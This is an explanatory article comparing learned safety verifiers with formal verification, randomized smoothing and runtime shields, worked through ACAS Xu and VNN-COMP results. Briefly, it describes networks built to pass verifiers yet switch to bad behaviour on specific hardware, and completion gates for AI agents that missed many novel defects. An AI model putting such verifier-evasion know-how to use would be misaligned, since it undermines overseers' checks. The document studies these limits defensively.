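# Judging a learned safety verifier against formal verification, randomized smoothing and runtime shields

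## What it means to certify a neural network

Certifying a neural network means establishing, by proof or by a statistical bound with a stated error, that the network behaves as required on far more inputs than anyone could test individually. Certification is needed because an image classifier that does well on ordinary test pictures will often change its answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts that stronger attacks later defeated most of the early defences against such alterations.

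Three established methods go further than testing. Formal verification proves a property of a network, randomized smoothing certifies a distance around an input within which the prediction cannot change, and a shield blocks unsafe actions when an agent chooses them. A learned safety verifier is a newer candidate for the same work. It is a trained model that judges, or helps to judge, whether a network, an output or an action is safe. It is appealing because it usually takes little compute to run. Whether it offers anything comparable to a guarantee depends on how its designers build and test it.

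### What a network computes, and why testing falls short

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the output a score for each possible label. The network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the results. The verification literature deals mostly with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the larger of its input and zero. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise.

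*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives an example network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and its output is y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose an output of −0.5 or lower is unsafe. At the input (0.3, 0.7), the first ReLU gives 0.6 and the second gives 0, so y is −0.6, which is unsafe.

If x₁ never exceeds 0.26 in service, the lowest possible output is −0.52, which is still unsafe, but unsafe inputs fill only about 0.6% of the permitted set. A hundred tests at random points would miss all of them slightly more often than not. If x₁ is capped at 0.24, the lowest output is −0.48 and no unsafe input exists, but a hundred tests would give the same clean result as a run that missed the unsafe inputs. Real networks can have thousands of inputs, the unsafe region can be far smaller, and an attacker will search for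 it. More tests raise the chance of finding an unsafe input, but passing them all never proves that none exists, because testing samples only finitely many points, as Gokavarapu (2025) points out in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*.

A proof needs a specification, which is an exact statement of the required behaviour, such as "no input with x₁ at most 0.24 yields an output of −0.5 or lower". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest, in which each problem consists of a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs, a network and a time limit. The organisers write the specification as a description of the forbidden case. A tool refutes the safety claim by producing one input that fits the description, and proves the claim by showing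 that no such input exists.

### Sound, complete, and the two acceptance rates

A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe case safe, and complete if it always reaches a correct yes or no, given enough time. Bound propagation on the toy network shows how a method can be sound without being complete. It computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed for any input in a given set. Over the full range of inputs, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between −2 and 1. Those limits are correct, but an upper limit of 1 does not settle whether y can reach +0.5, so the method has to return "unknown". The true maximum of y is 0. The computed limit is higher because the method treats the two ReLUs as independent, when the second can be large only where the first is even larger.

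Splitting the problem removes the slack. If the first ReLU is inactive, x₁ is at most 0, which forces the second to be inactive too, so y is 0. If the first is active, splitting on the second leaves two linear formulas, y = −2x₁ and y = −x₁ − x₂, and neither can be positive. This method, called branch and bound, divides the problem until the bounds on every part give an answer. The number of parts can grow exponentially, because a network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ patterns of active and inactive units. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), notes that the exact problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every large instance of such a problem quickly.

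A trained verifier can accept unsafe cases and reject safe ones, so judging it takes two rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of unsafe cases it accepts, and the true acceptance rate is the share of safe cases it accepts. Capping x₁ at 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.50 gives ten versions of the toy problem. An output of −0.5 or lower again counts as unsafe. The first four versions are safe and the other six are not. Three imaginary verifiers would score as follows.

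| Verifier | Accepts caps up to | False acceptance rate | True acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model with a slightly wrong threshold | 0.30 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Sound but cautious method | 0.10 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Verifier that rejects everything | none | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

The verifier in the last row has a false acceptance rate of zero, but it is useless because it accepts nothing. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calls this vacuous safety. The paper considers a gate, which is a verifier that must accept something before it can proceed, so a gate that accepts nothing stops the system it guards. Scrivens also observes that a sound gate has a false acceptance rate of zero "by construction, not by learning". A trained gate is not sound merely because it had no false acceptances on a test.

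How to weigh the two errors is a choice, and the competition's scoring shows that verification researchers think they should be weighed very unequally. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150, so one wrong verdict cancels fifteen correct ones.

### The question each established method answers

Formal verification tries to determine whether a particular network is safe on every input in a given set. Its tools analyze infinitely many inputs together, as in the interval calculation above, and return a proof, a counterexample, or no answer within the time allowed.

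Randomized smoothing tests whether a prediction is stable near a given input. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original model (the base classifier) on each and returns the most frequent answer. This procedure defines a new model, the smoothed classifier. When one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem gives a certified radius, the distance around the input within which the smoothed classifier's prediction provably stays the same. Cohen and colleagues make no assumption about the base classifier's design, so the method works on networks that were too large for the other certification techniques of its time. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, and because it guarantees only stability, a certified prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly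 and certifies at a given radius.

A shield checks whether an agent's current action is safe. Shielding comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, and it protects the agent during and after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that engineers compute the shield in advance from a specification and a model of the environment. In the strictest version, an action counts as safe only if the agent can still avoid every unsafe state afterwards, whatever the environment does.

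These are different questions, and a learned verifier can improve only on a method used for the same question. For instance, a classifier that screens single actions is an alternative to a runtime shield, but its accuracy has no bearing on whether a network is safe over a whole set of inputs.

### How strong a guarantee is

The strongest kind of guarantee covers every input in a set. If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, no input in the set violates the guarantee, so even an adversary who knows everything about the network can't find one.

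Randomized smoothing gives a slightly weaker guarantee, because the method can only estimate from samples how often the base classifier returns each answer under noise, and an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. Li and colleagues therefore require that, for any input that is not robust, the method withhold certification with at least a set probability, such as 99.9%, using randomness that is independent of the input. The remaining chance of a false certificate, at most 0.1% in this example, comes from the method's own random sampling. An attacker cannot raise that limit by choosing the input, and the operator can lower it by drawing more samples.

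A guarantee on average over test data describes how often a verifier erred on cases drawn from some source, and it extends to new cases only if they come from the same source. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey of learned safety proofs for controllers, rates these statistical error bounds as the least demanding form of assurance and calls their guarantees "relatively soft". *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that probabilistic guarantees in general may miss rare events.

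Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, measured how unreliable such a figure can be. They built gates that check whether an AI agent has finished its task, and tested them on work they had deliberately broken. The gates accepted none of 209 broken pieces, which by the usual statistics puts the false acceptance rate below about 1.8%. When the team then froze the gates and broke the work in new ways, the false acceptance rate was 23.3%. The first set of defects had also guided repairs to the gates, so the perfect score mostly confirmed that the repairs had worked on those defects. The gates were fixed rules written in code rather than learned. A trained gate can have the same problem, and is probably more prone to it, because training fits a model to its examples.

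### Where the learned part sits

The simplest learned verifier is a classifier that labels each case "safe" or "unsafe", with no further check on its verdict. Every error on an unsafe case is then a false acceptance, and the evidence for the verifier can only describe its average performance. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) reports tests of such classifiers as safety gates for systems that modify themselves over many rounds. None of the 18 configurations kept the total number of false acceptances bounded while continuing to let improvements through.

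A model can instead propose a certificate, an object that would prove safety if valid, and leave a separate procedure, the checker, to test whether it is valid. This works because checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one, as Giacobbe (2025) says in *Neural certificates*. In the toy network, for example, we can show that y cannot reach 0.5 when both ReLUs are active by adding up three facts: y + x₁ + x₂ = 0, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. Together they give y ≤ 0. The certificate is the recipe for this sum, and the checker only has to do the addition. The recipe can come from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess, because the checker rejects it if the sum doesn't prove the bound. Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2026) call the general approach certifiable machine learning in *Certificates in AI*.

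Trust then rests on the checker. This is an improvement because a checker can be a short program, while a verifier built for speed is a large one. But a checker isn't automatically trustworthy. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that a checker should meet a higher standard, ideally with a proof of its own soundness, and notes that the checker inside the verifier Marabou uses rounded computer arithmetic.

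The most modest role for learning is to guide a search in which every step is sound, whatever the learned component chooses. In the toy problem, the solver had to choose which ReLU to split first. The proof above started with the first ReLU and needed three parts, but starting with the second would have needed only two. Where the second ReLU is inactive, y is −ReLU(2x₁), which is never positive. Where it is active, x₁ is at least x₂ and so at least 0, which makes the first ReLU active too and leaves y = −x₁ − x₂. A poor choice makes the search longer and may leave it with loose bounds or no answer when time runs out, but it cannot produce a false proof. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a network to make these choices and roughly halved both the number of branches and the running time compared with the best hand-designed rule.

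These gains vary a good deal with the baseline. Swisa and Katz report average time savings of 5.88% to 56.20% on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The largest saving was over the weakest hand-written rule. Compared with the strongest rule, their method saved about 10% on safety properties and 6% on robustness queries. It still ran out of time on 23 of the 170 safety queries, compared with 25 for the hand-written rule that left the fewest unsolved.

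### Four questions for any verifier

We can compare methods this different by asking what each one guarantees, what assumptions the guarantee rests on, what resources the method requires, and how often it returns no answer or intervenes unnecessarily.

The first requires an exact object (a network on a set, a prediction near an input, an action in a state) and one of the strengths of guarantee above. The second is where strong guarantees most often turn out narrower than they sound. Most proofs about networks assume exact real-number arithmetic, while deployed networks round. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited such differences to build networks that behave well in theory but switch to bad behaviour on particular hardware or software. Every verifier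 they tested was vulnerable. Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. Before 2026, its rules allowed counterexamples a small numerical tolerance, so two tools could in principle give opposite verdicts and both be right. Shields depend on a correct model of the environment, which is harder to pin down. If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

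The methods require work at different times. Formal verification requires computation for each specification, while a shield requires most of its work before deployment, when engineers build the model and solve it. Randomized smoothing runs the base classifier many times for every prediction instead of once. A learned verifier needs little computation per verdict, but someone must first train it on cases whose true status is known. In Scrivens's setting, establishing that status takes exhaustive simulation or formal proof, which is the work the gate is meant to avoid.

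The last question is meant to catch methods that achieve safety by refusing too much. A formal verifier's refusals are timeouts and "unknown" answers, and a shield's are blocked actions that would have been harmless. A shield that plans for the worst possible environment blocks more of these actions because it treats unlikely events the same as likely ones. A classifier that gives a final verdict has a threshold, and its operator can almost always lower the false acceptance rate by making the threshold stricter, but this also lowers the true acceptance rate. A published figure for either rate therefore means little without the other, measured at the same threshold and on the same cases.

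## ACAS Xu: exact verification of a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it takes the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft, the ownship, to turn or to carry on. Its designers worked out the best advice for a large grid of situations and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes over 2 GB of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in under 3 MB. In 2017 these networks became the test case for Reluplex, an algorithm that determines exactly whether a ReLU network satisfies a given property, and they have been a standard benchmark since.

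Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to the intruder measured from the ownship's heading, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's, and the two speeds v_own and v_int. It outputs five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs, for a total of 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters.

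### Two properties written as inequalities

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties that the networks ought to have. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship. The score for clear of conflict should then stay low. In feet and feet per second:

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60 imply y_COC ≤ 1,500.

Property 3 concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. The network should not advise clear of conflict. With angles in radians:

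If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then y_COC is not the lowest score.

A counterexample to property 3 would be an input within those limits at which y_COC is less than or equal to each of the other four scores.

### How Reluplex searches

Apart from the ReLUs, such a query consists of linear equations for the weighted sums and linear inequalities for the conditions on inputs and outputs. The simplex method decides whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. It keeps a trial value for every variable. Some variables are free to change, and the equations determine the rest. When a determined variable falls outside its limits, the method looks for a free variable with room to move in a direction that reduces the violation. It swaps the roles of the two variables, then corrects the value that was outside its limits. If no free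 variable has room to move in such a direction, no solution exists.

A ReLU is linear in each of its two phases, active and inactive, so choosing a phase for every ReLU leaves a linear problem that simplex can solve. But 300 ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex therefore delays choosing phases as long as possible. It gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU relation, just as simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds.

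Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, x, and two ReLUs. The ReLUs take p₁ = x and p₂ = −x as inputs and produce r₁ and r₂, and the network outputs y = r₁ + r₂. They ask whether any x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Every variable starts at 0.

1. The value of y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The equation y = r₁ + r₂ now fails. Raising r₁ to 0.5 repairs it.
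3. The first ReLU is now inconsistent, with 0 going in and 0.5 coming out. Raising p₁ to 0.5 repairs it.
4. The remaining equations then require x = 0.5 and p₂ = −0.5. A ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, which is the value r₂ already has, so everything fits.

The search found x = 0.5 without choosing a phase, but repairs alone are not always enough. Suppose x must lie between −0.4 and 0.4. Proving that y cannot reach 0.5 then requires splitting into two cases, depending on whether the first ReLU is active. If it is active, x is at least 0, so y = x, which is at most 0.4. If it is inactive, x is at most 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 0.4.

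In the experiments, Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also tightened the bounds on the variables as it went, and after it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, these bounds often determined the phase of all the others. When it reached a contradiction, it traced which split was responsible and could undo several splits at once.

Katz and colleagues proved that the procedure is sound and complete if it uses exact arithmetic, but their program used rounded arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 swaps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that this precaution did not guarantee soundness, though it made the results more credible.

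### The results in 2017

General-purpose solvers could hardly handle these networks. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit each, two of the four logic solvers answered none and the other two answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds, but the ten properties were much harder than these queries.

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
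|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | 42 proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: never clear of conflict | 42 | 42 proved | 3 hours |
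| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Correct advice in a particular region | 1 each | all proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | not reported |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or "weak left" again | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

Altogether Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 cases, refuted 36 and timed out on 5, in about ten days of computing.

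The two violated properties failed for different reasons. Property 2 failed on 35 networks because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The team decided this behaviour was acceptable, so the specification was at fault. The failure of property 8 was a real defect. Reluplex found an input on which the network's output contradicted the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain the network. An exact verifier can only check a network against its specification, so someone still has to judge whether the specification is right.

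### The same benchmark now

The annual verification competition uses an expanded version of this benchmark, testing properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Each of the 186 cases has a limit of 116 seconds. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, three tools solved every case. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The first 45 cases in the published timings appear to test property 1, which holds in all of them. The tool PyRAT proved each in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, excluding start-up time. All 45 took it little more than a minute, whereas Reluplex had needed 110 hours for 41 of them.

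Some of the gain comes from faster hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor. Much of the rest comes from bound propagation, which the leading tools combine with splitting. ACAS Xu also suits these methods because it has only five inputs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that on small problems PyRAT can divide the input range instead of splitting on ReLUs.

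An exact algorithm can still give wrong answers if its implementation has bugs. Even on this old benchmark, three of the thirteen tools lost points for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 46 such answers, ACT had three, and nnenum had one.

### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input to a given ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. It is in NP because anyone can check a proposed input quickly by running the network on it.

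To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, they translated a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into it. 3-SAT asks whether a list of clauses, such as "a or not-b or c", can all be true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, let s = a + (1 − b) + c. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − s) is then 0 if the clause is false and 1 if it is true. A network can add up these values for all n clauses, and the specification asks whether the total can equal n. Inputs can also be fractions, so the network needs a way to exclude them. One that works is a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the specification can require it to be 0. (The filter printed in the paper lets a value such as 0.5 through, but this replacement preserves the result.)

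It follows that a method that solved every verification problem in polynomial time would prove that P equals NP, which is still an open question. This also applies to a learned verifier, because a trained model that was right about every network of every size and ran in polynomial time would itself solve an NP-complete problem.

The theorem is about the worst case as networks grow without limit, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. In the 2026 competition, four tools even solved all 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. NP-completeness also doesn't show that the worst case takes exponential time.

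A verifier's answer is easier to check when the property is false, because the counterexample is short. No known form of proof is always short for true properties, and one would exist only if the complexity classes NP and coNP were equal. Some verifiers write out proofs for a separate program to check, but this takes far more resources than only reporting whether the property holds.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tested a version of Marabou that writes proofs, with a limit of five hours and 16 GB of memory for each of 180 ACAS Xu queries. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require them.

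### From the network to the aircraft

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning that they describe a single run of a single network. Whether the aircraft collides is a closed-loop question, because it depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the whole system prevents collisions under assumptions that favoured it. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once. Encounters begin beyond the system's range, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. An encounter is unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

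The method works backwards from collisions. It rounds positions, headings and speeds to a grid before they reach the networks, so the networks can receive only a finite number of inputs. It divides all possible collisions into small sets. For each set, it computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeps only the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this step until it reaches a valid starting position, which means a collision is possible, or runs out of earlier states. If it runs out for every set, the rounded system is safe.

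A coarse grid produced 1,267,200 sets to check. The search usually found a collision in under a minute, and when Bak and Tran replayed such encounters on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, a fast intruder approaches from behind and the ownship has moved clear of its path, but the system commands a right turn that steers the ownship back into it. About a minute after the start, the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

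This does not contradict any of the 2017 proofs. The aircraft would collide even if all ten properties were true, because none of them covers any moment of that encounter. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder at 1,100, but property 3 applies only when the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and property 1 only at 1,145 or more.

Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system has no collisions under narrower conditions, when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. It does not extend to the original networks, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Bak and Tran found a collision when using the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below the speed range in the proof.

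They also tested how well random simulation finds collisions. On average, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, no collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882.

### What closed-loop tools can do

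*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's friendly competition for closed-loop verifiers, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. These tools generally work forwards from a set of possible states, alternating between the network and the physics to compute an enclosure that contains every state the system could reach next. The enclosure is usually somewhat larger than the true set, and the excess can build up from step to step.

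The benchmarks are correspondingly modest. In one, a car with an initial speed between 30 and 30.2 must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. Bak and Tran's analysis covered ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and encounters lasting over two and a half minutes. They note that earlier forward analyses of ACAS Xu had covered only specific scenarios with small sets of starting states.

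The 2026 benchmarks include VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. It uses nine networks, each with three inputs and 100 ReLUs. The guarantee also depends on how a tool models the system. For example, immrax models the controller as responding continuously, although the benchmarks specify updates at fixed intervals.

### What a learned verifier would have to add

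For the original ten properties, a trained model that answered "safe" or "unsafe" would add little. It might cut the computing time from a few seconds to a few milliseconds, but engineers run these checks before deployment, when a few seconds hardly matter, and they would give up soundness. The benchmark is also too small to establish a low error rate. It has 47 violated cases, and a verifier that wrongly accepted 6% of such cases would still get all 47 right about one time in twenty.

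Learned guidance of the kind Swisa and Katz tested can help direct the search without issuing the verdict, so it leaves soundness intact, though it matters less when the whole search takes seconds. AI can also write the verifier. Vibecheck, one of the three tools that solved every ACAS Xu case in 2026, is "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote code to its developers' instructions. Its verdicts come from an ordinary verification program, which people can inspect and test like any other.

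There is more room for improvement on questions that exact tools answer slowly or not at all, such as how likely a network is to violate a property, rather than whether it can. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on that probability for ACAS Xu networks. One of the methods used for comparison timed out on every case.

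Closed-loop safety is the more important gap. A classifier trained on random encounters would fill it poorly because collisions are rare. At equal altitude, a verifier that accepted every encounter would be right about 99.999% of the time but have a false acceptance rate of 100%. The classifier's training data would also contain few or no examples of the high-speed collisions that Bak and Tran found.

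A model that proposed dangerous encounters would be more useful, because replaying an encounter shows at once whether the aircraft collide. A model could also propose a barrier function for an exact checker to test. If valid, the function proves that the system can never get from its starting states to a collision. For ownships faster than 1,000 feet per second, it could provide a guarantee that Bak and Tran's proof lacks, one that covers the original networks, without rounding, at every moment of the flight.

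## VNN-COMP: bound propagation and the size of network it can handle

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs, while image classifiers have thousands of inputs and often millions of parameters. The best public record of how formal tools handle image classifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition held since 2020. Seven tools competed in 2025 and thirteen in July 2026. The tool α,β-CROWN, whose team is based at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won both times.

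### How the competition scores a tool

The 2025 organisers gave every team the networks in ONNX format and the specifications in VNN-LIB format, and ran all the tools themselves. Kaulen and colleagues explain that each team chose one of three cloud machines of equal cost, two of which had a graphics processor (GPU). A benchmark is a group of related cases, each with its own time limit. The limits within one benchmark could total at most six hours, enough for six one-hour cases or 100 cases of 3.6 minutes each, for example.

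On each benchmark, the organisers gave a tool 10 points for each correct answer and deducted 150 for each wrong one, then rescaled the totals so that the best tool received 100. A benchmark with 18 cases therefore counted as much as one with 1,080.

For most cases, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. When two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to supply a counterexample, and the organisers ran the network on it. This rule is sensible, but a tool that wrongly reports "proved" loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise it earns 10 points.

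The 2026 edition kept this scoring, according to Ladner and colleagues, although two of its benchmarks had time limits totalling 15 and 11.5 hours. Entrants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones count in the main ranking. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 in 2026, which might favour its own tool, but it had removed from three of them the cases its basic method could already prove. Teams may also tune their tools in advance, so the results show what experts can achieve with a tool, and an ordinary user may achieve less.

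### Bounding a small network

The leading tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how α,β-CROWN does this:

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 0.6. This holds because, as x increases, y stays at 0 until x = −0.5, climbs to 0.5 at x = 0, and then falls. But a verifier has to prove the bound without trying every x.

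**Intervals.** The input of the first ReLU lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so its output lies between 0 and 1.5. The second ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. This bound combines the first ReLU's output at x = 1 with the second's output at x ≤ 0, which cannot occur together.

**A linear relaxation.** Straight lines above and below each ReLU preserve some of its dependence on x. Gokavarapu gives the standard version. If a ReLU's input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output z satisfies three inequalities:

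z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, and z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

The first ReLU raises y, so the calculation needs a line above it. With l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, that line is 0.75x + 0.75. The second ReLU lowers y, so the calculation needs a line below it. Any line αx will do, provided that α is between 0 and 1. Together these give

y ≤ 0.75x + 0.75 − 2αx = 0.75 + (0.75 − 2α)x.

The largest value of the right-hand side is 0.75 + |0.75 − 2α|. A slope of 0 gives 1.5, no better than intervals, and a slope of 1 gives 2, which is worse. The best slope is 0.375, which cancels x and leaves a bound of 0.75. Since 0.75 is still above 0.6, the verdict so far is "unknown".

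The tool now splits the problem once, at x = 0. For x ≤ 0, the second ReLU is 0. The first ReLU's input now lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its upper bounding line becomes 0.5x + 0.5, which is at most 0.5. For x ≥ 0, both ReLUs are active and y = 0.5 − x, which is at most 0.5. Both parts satisfy the specification, so the proof is complete, and the bound of 0.5 equals the true maximum of y.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, though a bad choice makes the bound loose. α,β-CROWN can therefore search for good slopes with the gradient methods used to train networks. A trained model could also suggest the slopes without risking soundness.

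The β in the name deals with splits. In the example, the split simply halved the range of x. In a deep network, the tool usually splits on a hidden ReLU, and the resulting condition involves many inputs at once. Suppose that in the part with x ≤ 0, the tool still had to maximise over the full range from −1 to 1. The line 0.5x + 0.5 would then reach 1. But −βx is never negative when x ≤ 0 and β ≥ 0, so adding it keeps the bound valid:

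y ≤ 0.5 + (0.5 − β)x.

With β = 0.5, x drops out and the bound is 0.5 again. The tool can search for the best β the same way it searches for the best slopes.

### From two ReLUs to an image classifier

The usual specification for an image classifier is that the correct label keeps the highest score under every permitted change to the image. For each rival label, α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the correct label's score minus the rival's. It works backwards from this difference, replacing each ReLU with a line, until the bound depends only on the pixels. If the bound is not positive, the tool splits the problem and bounds many parts at once on a GPU.

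The tool can tighten the bounds further by adding cutting planes, which are inequalities that link several ReLUs, or, for smaller networks, by calling an exact optimizer. In 2025 the team added another refinement, which discards regions already known to be safe. It more than halved both problem size and running time on one kind of control problem. Engineers can also use the tool from MATLAB, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates.

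SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in 2026, gives a rough idea of how much the splitting contributes. It looks for a counterexample, computes linear bounds and optimises the slopes, then stops without splitting. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, though some of the difference comes from SuperSimple running without a GPU. Simple bounds were enough to prove 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved in a malware-classification benchmark. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, SuperSimple proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

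### What the tools left unsolved

In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases, leaving 6.2% unsolved. In 2025 it left 4.6% of 2,699 cases unsolved, but the 2026 track included harder benchmarks. In each year, 1,080 of the cases came from a sentence-classification benchmark with very small networks. α,β-CROWN solved all of these cases, which lowered its overall unsolved rate in both years.

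It solved every case in 13 of the 24 benchmarks in 2026. Of the 209 cases it left unsolved, 199 came from six image classification benchmarks, shown in the last six rows of this table. The first two rows are for contrast.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN, 2026 | Unsolved by PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
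| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 12.5% | 11.5% | 45.0% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 15.0% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 35.5% | 20.0% | 40.5% |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 4.4% | 20.0% | 97.8% |
| Networks with certified training | not reported | 3,072 or more | new in 2026 | 36.7% | 73.3% |
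| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 37.5% | 38.5% | 65.0% |

The years are only roughly comparable, because some benchmarks use new test cases each time. The figures for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers also make a typical image seem harder to verify than it is, because the α,β-CROWN team removed the easy proofs from those benchmarks. For traffic signs, no tool proved any property in either year, and every solved case was a counterexample.

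### Why parameter count misleads

The vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left a larger share of cases unsolved on them than on any other benchmark. They classify CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories. The designers deliberately kept them small, with two or three layers and three attention heads (the parts that let a transformer combine information from different patches of the image). The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The specification allows each colour value of each pixel to change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Verifiers have 100 seconds per case.

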